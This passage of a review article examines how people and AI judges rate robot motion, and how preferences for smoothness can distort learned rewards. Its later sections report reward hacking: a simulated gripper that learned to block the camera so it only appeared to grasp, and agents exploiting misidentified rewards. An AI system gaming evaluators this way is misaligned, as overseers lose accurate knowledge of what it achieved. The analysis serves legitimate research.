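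Forethought made the robot more appealing without making it seem more competent. It also made people more certain that they knew what the robot was trying to do (5.69, up from 5.20), but it didn't make their descriptions reliably more accurate. The measure of accuracy was crude, since a description counted as correct only if it contained one of two chosen verbs. Descriptions of the door task were correct 84% of the time, compared with 29% for the task in which the robot directed someone into a room. Even so, the lack of a clear gain in accuracy is a poor result for motion that is supposed to make a robot easier to read.

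The reactions are more relevant to failure. Reacting raised the robot's rating for competence and intelligence by 0.86 points, almost as much as succeeding did (0.88). If the two effects add up, a robot that failed and slumped would score about 4.3, the same as one that succeeded and didn't react.

However, Takayama and colleagues don't report averages for the four combinations of reaction and outcome, or an interaction between the two. The overall effect of reacting would still be 0.86 points if celebrating had raised a successful robot's rating by 1.72 and slumping had done nothing for a failed one. It is plausible that a reaction can make up for failure, but the published averages don't establish it.

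The experiment doesn't favour either the additive or the consistency model. The robot's reactions always suited the outcome, so the reacting robot was both more expressive and more consistent. To test the models, researchers would need a robot that celebrates after dropping the drink. An additive model that rewards lively motion predicts people would still give it some credit, while a consistency model predicts they would think less of it.

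People may also have had a good reason to think the reacting robot was smarter. A robot that slumps after dropping a drink has apparently detected the failure, so it might fetch another drink, while one that rolls away as if nothing had happened probably won't. This inference is sound only if the robot reacts because it detected the failure, and in these films an animator created the reaction.

The reactions could also have helped viewers work out whether the task had succeeded. The questionnaire asked people to describe what happened in each ending, so the researchers could have checked whether anyone mistook a failure for a success, but they didn't report doing so. They also used 1,063 degrees of freedom to compare reacting and non-reacting robots, although only 273 people took part and each saw just one kind, so the result is probably less certain than their statistics suggest.

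### Straining at a cup that won't move

A reaction shows that a robot has failed, but not why. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions to show both what a robot is trying to do and what is stopping it. Their simulated PR2 faced five impossible tasks, such as lifting a cup that was too heavy or opening a locked cabinet. In each, the robot's hand reached the object and could go no further.

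The planner then moved the rest of the robot's body in the direction in which its hand would have gone. With the heavy cup, the hand stayed on the cup while the elbow rose. The planner gave each body part's movement a score:

score = |v| × |w| × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here v is the movement of the elbow, shoulder or base, w is the movement the hand would have made, and θ is the angle between them. The planner searched for a high total score, with a penalty for large steps between consecutive postures. It also had to keep the hand still and avoid collisions.

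The exponent k determines how much direction matters compared with distance. Suppose the hand should have moved straight up. If k is 1, an elbow that swings 15 cm at an angle of 45° scores 10.6 (15 × 0.71), while one that rises 10 cm vertically scores 10. If k is 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their user studies, the diagonal swing scores only 5.3 and the vertical movement still scores 10. Without the higher exponent, the planner produced an exaggerated lifting motion in which the elbow twisted inwards.

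Two preliminary tests with 60 people each determined the timing of the motion. People found the motion clearest when the robot strained quickly and relaxed more slowly, and when it did so three times instead of once.

In the main experiment, 120 people watched either this motion or a simpler one in which the robot reached the object, drew back and returned, also three times. When they ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the straining motion put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the others. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks, where a hand resting against a box or shelf gives little clue to what the robot is trying to do. People who saw the straining motion also understood the cause of the failure better, giving the correct cause an average rank of 1.98 out of five, compared with 3.02 for the others.

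Participants then saw the other motion too and compared the two robots. They considered the straining robot more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to help it and work with it again. The reported statistics imply that the average difference in trust was about 0.5 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants, a moderate effect. For teammate ratings, the average difference was about 0.85 times its standard deviation.

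The robot never succeeded with either motion, so the better ratings didn't reflect better performance. Participants probably knew it had failed, because some of the statements they rated named the task and the reason the robot couldn't do it. The difference in ratings is the clearest evidence in these experiments that motion can improve people's opinions of a robot they know has failed.

The improvement may be reasonable, though. Someone who can see that the cup is too heavy can pick it up for the robot, whereas a robot that keeps touching the cup and backing away shows its partner little about what is wrong. That behaviour is also odd, which makes the straining motion look better by comparison. Kwon and colleagues didn't test a robot that tried once and stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how much straining improves on an ordinary failure.

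As with the reactions, this result fits the consistency model loosely, because the motion suited the failure. But without a successful robot for comparison, nobody can tell whether people liked the match between motion and outcome or would have liked the expressive motion anyway. Straining could also mislead raters who score progress as well as success. It looks like effort but doesn't move the cup any further, so a rater who gives partial credit for a good attempt might reward a display the robot produced after its actual attempt had ended.

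### Catching mistakes before they happen

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* comes closer to measuring whether people think a robot succeeded. Participants had to decide whether the robot was about to fail, and the researchers could check their decisions.

Sixty people each supervised an arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it necessary. Without help, the good robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and the bad robot in 25%. In half of the failures, the shape would have gone into a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes entirely. The arm's path was legible, predictable or illegible. An illegible path first headed towards places where the arm wasn't going. Participants believed that the robot was learning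 from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but the researchers had fixed its paths beforehand and everyone received the full payment.

People trusted the bad robot too much and the good robot too little, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People failed to correct 11.3% of the bad robot's impending failures, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the attempts that the good robot would have completed, compared with 2.0% for the bad robot.

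These percentages come from different numbers of attempts, because the bad robot had 48 impending failures and the good one only 16. People supervising the bad robot missed about five failures and made almost no unnecessary corrections. Those supervising the good robot missed less than one failure on average but made about five unnecessary corrections. Both groups therefore got between five and six decisions wrong out of 64, so the robot's record affected the kind of mistakes people made much more than the number.

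Tiredness probably doesn't explain the missed failures, even though the bad robot needed correcting three times as often, because people missed more failures in the first half of the experiment than in the second. The researchers suggest instead that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt. People also intervened earlier with the good robot. When its motion was legible, it had 16% of its path left at the moment of correction, compared with 4% for the bad robot.

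This resembles the disappointment explanation for the card game, in which students were harder on a smooth robot that made mistakes. In this experiment, though, people's expectations came from the robot's record rather than its style. If a high standard makes people quicker to find fault, any motion that raises expectations could have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't vary smoothness.

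Legibility had no reliable effect on how accurately people predicted failure. This is disappointing, because failure ought to be easier to predict when the arm clearly heads for the wrong hole. The experiment had only ten people in each of its six groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. People also tended to wait until the arm had nearly arrived before predicting, especially with the bad robot, and by then the goal was mostly clear even when the path was illegible. Legible motion might help more if people had to decide early.

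A correction also doesn't always show what someone believed. A person might see that the arm is heading for the wrong hole but grab it too late, or nudge an arm that is probably fine because a failure would cost money. Even so, this is the only one of these experiments that compared people's decisions with a fixed criterion for success, and it found no sign that the look of the motion misled them.

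The researchers advise against reading too much into the absence of a correction when the robot is highly competent, but their figures are inconsistent with the paper's other rates. They report that 7.1% of the good robot's uncorrected attempts were headed for failure, compared with 4.1% of the bad robot's. The other rates imply about 1% for the good robot and 26% for the bad one. If those rates are right, anyone who trains a robot from such corrections should instead treat an uncorrected attempt as strong evidence of success for the good robot and much weaker evidence for the bad one.

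## What do people look at when they compare recordings of robots?

Most participants in the experiments so far described their impression of a robot. People who label recordings only have to pick the better of two clips, usually shown side by side. They may make a hundred of these choices in a sitting, and the labels don't include their reasons. Researchers can study what they looked at by comparing their choices with what happened in the clips, but most of the evidence comes from asking them.

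### Explaining 36 choices

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *FARPLS*. They showed 12 people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, clips of a simulated arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. The nine clips made 36 possible pairs, and people took about 26 seconds to compare each pair. The participants then watched a recording of their own screen, explained what they had been thinking, and answered interview questions.

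All 12 participants gave safety or efficiency as their top priority. Six talked about smoothness, five about the angle of the can, and five about how the gripper grasped it. Lyu and colleagues grouped these three under "task quality", which participants recognised less readily as a criterion.

Smoothness may have influenced these choices more than the stated reasons suggest. People who have to justify a choice may prefer a reason that sounds respectable, such as "it was safer" rather than "it looked nicer". Smooth motion may also be part of what made an arm look safe, in which case people who cited safety were partly responding to smoothness.

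People's criteria also changed as they worked. One participant thought at first that the arm must not knock the can over, because it would then be unable to grab it. After seeing an arm knock the can over and still grab it, he changed how much weight he gave to collisions, so his early and late labels followed different rules. Another participant missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Raters who miss a collision can choose the less safe clip even if they put safety first.

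### Turning the criteria into numbers

From the interviews and earlier research, Lyu and colleagues drew up a list of eleven features and calculated them from the simulator's records:

| Criterion | Feature | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision | Number of contacts between objects, except the robot's fingers touching the target can |
| Safety | Distance | The can's smallest distance from each table edge and greatest height above the table |
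| Safety | Contact force | Largest force from the robot's hand |
| Efficiency | Speed | Average speed of the hand |
| Efficiency | Path length | Distance covered while reaching, grasping and carrying |
| Efficiency | Time | Time for each of those stages and for the whole task |
| Efficiency | Power usage | Total joint rotation, as a rough substitute |
| Task quality | Speed smoothness | Total size of the hand's accelerations |
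| Task quality | Trajectory smoothness | Total change in the hand's direction |
| Task quality | Orientation | Largest angle between the hand and the can |
| Task quality | Grasp position | Largest offset between the centres of the hand and the can during the grasp |

Task success isn't on the list. Neither smoothness measure uses jerk, and both can give strange results. If an arm speeds up once and slows down once along a straight line, the magnitude of its acceleration, added up over time, is twice its top speed, however gently it reaches that speed. Of the two half-metre reaches described earlier, the minimum-jerk one has a top speed of 0.47 m/s and a total of 0.94 m/s, while the one with abrupt starts and stops has a top speed of 0.33 m/s and a total of 0.67 m/s, so the abrupt one counts as smoother.

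The measure of trajectory smoothness adds up the angles through which the hand turns. A right-angled corner and a gentle quarter-circle both add 90 degrees, so the measure picks up wobbling and wandering better than it picks up sharp corners.

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) instead scores robots by their root mean square jerk:

instability = √(average of jerk² over the trajectory)

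This would correctly penalise the abrupt reach. So a researcher who wants to know whether people prefer smooth motion could get different answers from the same labels, depending on the formula.

### Pointing out what raters miss

In their main study, Lyu and colleagues had 42 new people each label 105 different pairs, drawn from 30 clips, plus ten repeated pairs. Half of them saw only the two videos and a progress bar. The other half used FARPLS, a labelling system that also had buttons for jumping to moments such as collisions. For each clip, FARPLS displayed a chart of its most unusual feature, meaning the one with the largest z-score, ignoring the sign:

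z = (value − average) / standard deviation

For example, if the clips lasted 6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, a clip of 7.5 seconds would have a z-score of 3. The system would show its duration unless another feature was further from average.

People who used FARPLS gave the same answer to a repeated pair of recordings 89% of the time, compared with 79% for people who didn't use it. They also took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. They didn't find the work more mentally demanding, and they weren't reliably more confident in their labels.

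More consistent labels aren't necessarily better ones. The chart directs attention to what is unusual about a clip, which may not be important. A rater who only follows the chart will probably give the same answer when the same pair returns, even if that answer is poor. FARPLS also showed people contrasting pairs early on, encouraged them when they were consistent, and suggested a break when they weren't. Lyu and colleagues tested all these changes together, so we don't know how much the highlighting contributed.

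In interviews afterwards, the researchers went through the eleven features with the 21 people who had used the plain version. All 21 had noticed collisions and 19 had noticed trajectory smoothness, but only 14 had noticed speed and 14 had noticed speed smoothness. The FARPLS users said they had noticed every feature, which is unsurprising because the system included them all.

These answers need some scepticism. Three users of the plain version said they noticed power usage and seven said they noticed contact force, but Lyu and colleagues say neither is visible in the videos. These users may have guessed from the motion, or claimed to have noticed something because the interviewer made it sound important. Users may also notice a feature without giving it much weight. One participant said he would consider features such as power usage only when the clips were too similar on his main criteria,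 such as collisions and trajectory smoothness.

### When every robot succeeds

A more basic limit of the main study is that every clip showed a successful attempt, so raters always compared two arms that had both put the can in the bin. The study therefore can't show whether people would choose a graceful failure over a clumsy success. The researchers had also removed human demonstrations longer than eight seconds, so the slowest attempts were missing. When every attempt succeeds, raters have little except motion to compare, and smoothness may matter more to them than it would if some had failed.

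People have strong preferences between successful attempts. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten people compared pairs of clips showing successful attempts at 11 tasks. In each pair, one clip showed a robot following a movement taken from a video of a human hand, and the other showed a robot steered remotely by a person. Raters didn't know which was which. They preferred the movement taken from video in about 70% of comparisons, the remotely steered one in about 17%, and neither in the rest.

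The two methods may have differed in speed, path and hesitation at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of these differences people liked. The researchers also told raters to consider whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether the trajectory was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. The choices show how people applied those criteria, but not which criteria they would have chosen themselves.

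### Preference against progress

Evaluations of real robots include failures, and some record both the evaluator's preference and a score for progress on the task. RoboArena, which compared control programs at seven institutions, is the most informative because Atreya and colleagues report how often the two disagreed. The evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores in 11% of the 612 comparisons.

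That figure includes pairs in which the evaluator gave both robots the same progress score but still preferred one, as well as pairs in which the evaluator preferred the robot with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues don't count these separately, so 11% is an upper limit on how often evaluators preferred the robot they had scored lower.

The paper quotes the reasons evaluators gave in seven comparisons, all with equal progress scores. Five of the reasons were about how the preferred robot had gone about the task:

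- It finished at the first try, while the other dropped a computer mouse and had to pick it up again.
- It hesitated at first but then moved quickly, while the other was sluggish.
- It moved decisively, while the other got there by chance after several attempts.
- It went straight for a drawer, while some plastic food distracted the other on the way.
- It returned to its starting pose after putting down a cup, while the other kept grabbing at it.

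The other two reasons were about where an object ended up. One evaluator, for instance, thought it more natural to take something out of a bowl and put it down next to the bowl. In those cases the progress score was too crude to record a difference in outcome, and the preference may have had nothing to do with motion.

The evaluators mention speed and decisiveness in these explanations, but none mentions smoothness. Several of their complaints are also about more than looks. A robot that needs three attempts may fail next time, so an evaluator could reasonably prefer one that needs a single attempt. The seven examples were chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show how common each reason was. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

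Preference and progress agreed in 89% of comparisons, but the same person supplied both, so the look of a robot's motion could have influenced both and made them agree. An evaluator who admired one robot's motion, for example, might have given it 70 for progress instead of 60 and then also preferred it.

Evaluators' preferences will also tend to match the progress scores if the robot that moves better usually makes more progress. Suppose the same robot did better on both in 500 of the 612 comparisons. An evaluator who judged only the motion would then have agreed with the progress scores 82% of the time. To find out how strongly motion affects preferences, researchers need to look at the comparisons in which motion and progress favoured different robots.

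The disagreements seem to have done little harm to the overall ranking of the programs. The ranking that Atreya and colleagues estimated from preferences correlated well with one based on average progress over 4,284 attempts. But the evaluators also gave the progress scores, so this comparison wouldn't reveal an error that affected both measures.

The project also used a language model to summarise evaluators' comments into a report on each program. The model's instructions gave "smooth trajectories" as an example of a strength to look for, so praise for smoothness in these reports is weak evidence that evaluators cared about it.

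### Comparing two failures

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons on four kinds of robot at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Evaluators didn't know which program was controlling the robot. They recorded a preference or a tie, progress scores, comments, and a rating of the task's difficulty.

The main ranking is based on success instead of preference. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a program's ability and a task's difficulty, as if the program were competing against the task. If both robots fail, this counts as evidence that the task was hard, regardless of which one failed more gracefully. Evaluators' liking for certain motion therefore doesn't affect the ranking, provided that they judge success correctly.

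No program succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of the six task categories. If two programs each had a 13% chance of success and their results were independent, both would fail in 76% of comparisons and exactly one would succeed in 23%. Most preferences in such an evaluation are therefore between two failures. In FARPLS, all comparisons are between two successes. Neither gives many chances to see people choose between a clumsy success and a graceful failure.

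Partial progress can distinguish some failed attempts from each other, but not all. Nguyen and colleagues made 901 comparisons between general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and programs built specifically for robots. Progress was equal in 242 of these (27%). An evaluator who preferred one robot in such a pair must have responded to something the progress scores didn't capture, so these pairs would be a good place to look for an effect of motion.

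Progress scores can also reward motion that looks purposeful. In another part of RoboColosseum, programs first trained on demonstrations of each task, and evaluators scored them against a fixed list of steps. When the task was to take a screwdriver out of a box, approaching the screwdriver earned one point out of four, and touching it in a failed attempt to grasp it earned two. A robot could score 50% without grasping the screwdriver. This scoring is sensible for measuring how far a program got, but it means that a preference can agree with a progress score because both reflect a visible attempt.

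The choice of raters also matters. Before crowdworkers compared simulated robots for Jangir and colleagues, they had to pass a quiz of ten pairs with known correct answers. The pass mark was eight, which someone guessing would reach only about 5% of the time, so the quiz removes most careless raters. People who judge by smoothness would fail only if the smoother robot was the wrong answer in at least three pairs.

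### How much weight does motion get?

A direct estimate of how much smoothness or speed affects preferences, once success is taken into account, is hard to find. The calculation itself is simple. Researchers could use the Bradley-Terry model and build each robot's score from its features, which gives

log-odds of preferring A = aΔS + bΔM + cΔV

ΔS is the difference in success between robots A and B (1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise). ΔM and ΔV are the differences in smoothness and speed, measured in standard deviations. The weights a, b and c are those that best fit people's choices. If a were 3 and b were 0.5, a robot that failed would have to be six standard deviations smoother than an equally fast one that succeeded to have an even chance of being chosen, which would almost never happen. If a were only 1, two standard deviations would be enough.

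Lyu and colleagues had the labels and features needed to estimate b and c among successful attempts, but didn't estimate them. They couldn't have estimated a, because ΔS was always zero. RoboArena stored recordings of every attempt along with the evaluators' answers, so researchers could calculate jerk and speed from the recordings and estimate all three weights, though Atreya and colleagues didn't. Even then, b wouldn't show whether evaluators misread the attempts or just preferred one way of moving.

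The estimate would also require smoothness and success to vary separately, and there is good evidence that they do. *RoboEval* compared two control programs, π0.5 and ACT, on packing a box. They succeeded at similar rates, 54% and 48%, but π0.5 had four times the jerk and moved the arm nearly three times as far. On lifting a tray, their success rates were 32% and 26%, and π0.5 had five times the jerk. Clips from these two programs would provide many pairs with the same outcome but obviously different motion.

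*Beyond Task Success* (2026) warns that smoothness measures can be misleading when a failed robot barely moves. An arm that freezes has almost no jerk, so it would count as extremely smooth. Raters would probably prefer a jerky arm that at least reached the cup. Researchers who recorded both attempts only as failures could then wrongly conclude that people dislike smooth motion. To avoid this, they would have to record progress as well as success, and count frozen arms separately.

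## How does a liking for certain motion enter a learned reward?

A liking for smooth motion can distort the scores or rankings people give robots. If engineers train a robot on those ratings, the liking can also change how the robot behaves. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the program that chooses its actions) to collect more reward. Engineers often fit a reward model to people's preferences because it is hard to write a formula for something like how well a robot has cleaned a table.

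### From labels to a trained robot

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward learned from human choices could train agents in simulated robotics and video games. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learned to predict their choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained to raise the score the network gave it, and its new behaviour supplied more clips to compare.

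The network scores each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores is the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. This assumption helps with random errors but not with a consistent liking for smooth motion, which the fitting procedure cannot distinguish from part of the goal.

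Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human labels per task. These agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although each result with human labels came from a single run. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The researchers instructed them to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only events they had seen.

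In most of these tasks, a short clip shows most of what a rater needs to see, because a viewer can tell at any moment whether a simulated cheetah is running to the right. But if a robot takes six seconds to deliver a cup and the system cuts the attempt into four equal clips, only the last clip shows whether the cup arrived. Raters who compare the other clips can judge only how the robot approaches the target.

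A preference about how a robot looks can also help it learn. In a task with a simulated robot called Ant, raters were asked to prioritize standing upright. The agent did much better with the raters' labels than with labels calculated from the true reward, apparently because staying upright was a useful step towards moving well.

### A smooth failure against a rough success

In the earlier example, raters gave 2 points for success and 1 for smoothness, so they picked a smooth failure over a rough success 27% of the time.

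If the outcome is out of view and raters don't guess at it, they can give credit only for smoothness. The failure still gets 1 point but the success gets none, so raters pick the failure 73% of the time. When half the pairs hide the outcome, the failure wins 50% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward is the same for both attempts even though the raters cared twice as much about success as about smoothness.

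This happens only if the reward model has information that the raters lacked, such as the simulator's record of where the cup ended up. If the model's input were exactly what the raters saw, it would learn only about smoothness from the pairs with hidden outcomes, and it could still learn the correct values from the other pairs.

More varied comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters also compare attempts that differ only in outcome, attempts that differ only in smoothness, and smooth successes with rough failures, all in equal numbers and with half the outcomes hidden. The best-fitting values are then about 0.83 for success and 0.89 for smoothness.

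Raters who guess at hidden outcomes can make the distortion worse. In the recordings described earlier, smooth arms delivered nine cups in ten and jerky arms four in ten. A rater who knows this will expect the smooth attempt to be worth 2.8 points and the rough one 0.8, and will pick the smooth failure 88% of the time when its outcome is hidden. Over all the pairs, the smooth failure now wins 57% of the time, so the reward model gives it the higher score. The raters' guesses were reasonable for those recordings, but the reward model turns them into a lasting reward for smoothness.

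### Why training enlarges the effect

Smoothness can cost a robot some success even if every rater sees every outcome and the reward model learns their values perfectly. Suppose training could produce either of two policies:

| Policy | Success rate | Smoothness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 60% | 1.0 | 2 × 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.2 |
| Rough | 80% | 0.2 | 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 |

Training favours the smooth policy, although it fails twice as often. No one misjudged what the robot did, and the result follows from the raters' values. But an engineer who wanted the robot to deliver as many cups as possible has trained the wrong policy. With success worth 2 points, the rough policy would score higher only if smoothness were worth less than half a point.

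Training enlarges the effect partly because it doesn't preserve disagreement among raters. If two clips had scores of 2.2 and 1.8, raters would choose the higher-scoring one only 60% of the time. But a training algorithm that can produce either behaviour optimises for the one with the higher score, so a slight preference among raters can determine what the robot always does.

Training also favours the easiest way to raise the agent's score. If smoothing out a movement is easier than learning a difficult grasp, smoothness may improve first and most. The agent can also produce movements unlike any in the labelled clips, and nobody has checked whether the reward model scores those movements sensibly.

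When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new labels throughout training lets people mark down such behaviour. It will do less to correct a liking for smooth motion, because raters who like smooth failures will keep approving of them.

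### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known example of a robot's behavior misleading its raters. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

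This was an illusion of viewpoint, and it doesn't show that people like a certain style of motion. Raters apparently couldn't tell from that angle that the gripper was in front of the object, and a still picture could have misled them in the same way. The remedy supports this reading, because the lines made depth easier to see without making the motion less attractive. The example does show that training can produce a policy that exploits a weakness in raters' judgement. OpenAI doesn't report how many labels were wrong or how often the robot used the trick.

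The same account includes a likelier example of taste affecting a learned reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. The robot trained on that formula did a backflip too, but they thought it looked much less elegant. The comparisons may have conveyed something about good form that the formula left out. However, the researchers made the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves, and they describe only one handwritten formula. Good form is also arguably part of doing a backflip.

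### Reward confusion without biased raters

A surface feature can enter a learned reward even if no rater likes it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had a computer label pairs of simulated attempts according to a known true reward, so human taste could not affect the labels. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 labelled pairs for each task, trained policies on it, and compared those policies with ones trained on the true reward.

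| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move the tip of an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models were good at identifying the better of two recorded attempts, but they worked poorly for training agents. They scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the problem was the learned rewards, not the agents' ability to maximize them.

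In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. In the recorded attempts, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher true reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm while speeds were modest. With a weight of 0.1 per unit of speed, for example, speeds between 0 and 2 could change a score by at most 0.2. But an agent that learned to spin at a speed of 100 would gain 10 points, perhaps more than it could get by reaching the target.

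The feeding robot made a different mistake. In most recordings the spoon approached the face from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. In itch scratching, the robot swung the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tip near the itch.

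Tien and colleagues then tested what makes such confusion more likely. Distractor features are inputs to the reward model that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds in Reacher. The Reacher policy improved as the researchers removed more of these features. Removing them didn't help in feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed. An engineer might therefore stop a model from rewarding speed by withholding joint speeds, but only if speed is irrelevant to the task.

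Imperfect labels also made the policies much worse, though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. The researchers simulated raters who sometimes chose the worse attempt, gave more weight to later moments, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or reversed 10% of their labels at random. In one version, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. None of the simulated raters consistently liked one kind of motion, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage such a liking would do.

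The most relevant test for hidden outcomes varied what the reward model could observe in the feeding task. When the model had no information about the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. When the model had that information, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. This is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so other parts of the set-up presumably differed. The reward model needed the information to learn what the task was, even though the robot could do the task without it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

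Adding more labels helped much more in some tasks than in others. Increasing the number of labelled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in itch scratching only from zero to 1.3%. For a simulated running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the larger sets of labels produced a reward that roughly matched the true one. Confusion can therefore be avoided, and it seems less likely when the goal is simple and the model can observe it directly.

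In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to study the same problem, which they call reward confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents usually walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success. A reward model can then learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

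This is close to rewarding a robot for smoothness, because calm water is a visible result of how the agent moves and isn't the goal. Recordings in which the agent stops in the wrong place would expose the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a method that looks for the recording whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty. It collects comparisons until it can place that recording in an ordered list, then infers how the recording compares with everything else on the list.

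In the simplest water task, the average return (the total true reward) was 18.1 with this method and 12.9 with ordinary preference learning. In a version with lava to avoid, it was 17.7 with this method and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. Ordinary preference learning did worse mainly because it sometimes learned to reward the wrong thing. The evidence is modest, since each method had only five runs per task and the reported p-values are as high as 0.1. The method also relies on fairly consistent labels, and it can't help if raters themselves prefer calm water.

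### Teaching a style on purpose

People can deliberately teach a robot a style through the same kind of comparisons. In *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, Zhou and Dragan (2018) trained an arm to look happy, sad or hesitant while it carried, placed or handed over an object. A person saw pairs of movements and chose the one that better expressed the style. The happy and sad styles took 16 labels each, and the hesitant style took 15.

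The arm's planner then looked for the movement with the lowest total cost:

cost = style cost + λ × (sum of squared steps between postures)

The second part favours short, efficient movements, and λ sets how much efficiency matters. In one version, the style cost was a weighted sum of a few features that the researchers had chosen after recording an actress. The happy style's cost was

0.03 × reach − 0.79 × height + 0.38 × tilt

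Reach is the hand's distance from the robot's base, height is how high the hand is, and tilt is how far it points away from straight up. Because the planner minimises cost, the negative weight on height makes the hand move higher, and the positive weight on tilt discourages it from drooping. For the sad style, the weights on reach, height and tilt were 0.97, 0.42 and −0.50, so the hand stayed close to the base, low and pointing down. In another version, a neural network learned the style cost from the whole movement.

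In a test with 60 people, movements from both versions looked more like the intended style than neutral movements did. Another 30 people identified the styles better from these movements. For hesitation, people most often chose the neural network's movement, which started slowly and then sped up. The other version had learned to start fast and slow down near the goal. People's choice fits the earlier experiment, in which an arm carrying a cup looked especially competent when it started fast and then slowed down.

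Sixteen labels are very few, though these came from someone who was asked only about style. Labels about which robot did better would contain a weaker signal about style, mixed with judgements of success. But evaluations often collect thousands of labels, so a reward model could learn even a weak signal.

Zhou and Dragan prevented style from competing with the task. Their planner had to move the arm from start to goal without a collision, so it could choose a sadder route but couldn't gain points for sadness by stopping halfway. In the example of the two policies, smoothness and success were parts of the same sum, so the agent could trade one for the other. Engineers can't always separate style from success this way, because a planner can guarantee that a path ends in the right place but not that a real gripper will hold a slippery cup.

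None of these experiments traces a measured human bias about motion through to a trained policy. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on human labels but didn't measure whether their raters favoured certain motion beyond what the task required. Tien and colleagues traced errors through to the trained policy but used computer-generated labels. The style experiment planned movements from human labels about motion, but the person was supposed to judge the style. Each step from a rater's liking to a robot's failure is therefore plausible, but none of these studies shows the whole sequence or how much it lowers the robot's success rate.

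### When an AI model gives the reward

Many engineers now use a vision-language model to judge a robot's attempts. Such a model can reward an attempt that only looks successful, even without a human liking for pleasant robots. *RoboReward* (2026) describes three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model. The model gave full marks to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer, but only two out of five when the robot succeeded. It also gave full marks when the robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of clearly placing it there.

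Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how well 13 models could tell success from failure in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Their paper, *FailBench*, reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, scored highest, at 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether parts touch or fit together. The study didn't include the newest models, which may do better.

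The researchers also read through some of the mistakes made by another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, which seemed to judge the approach instead of the outcome. For example, it counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another case, a gripper seemed to be holding some grapes from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and still answered that the robot had succeeded. Much the same illusion fooled OpenAI's raters, who lacked the evidence to avoid it.

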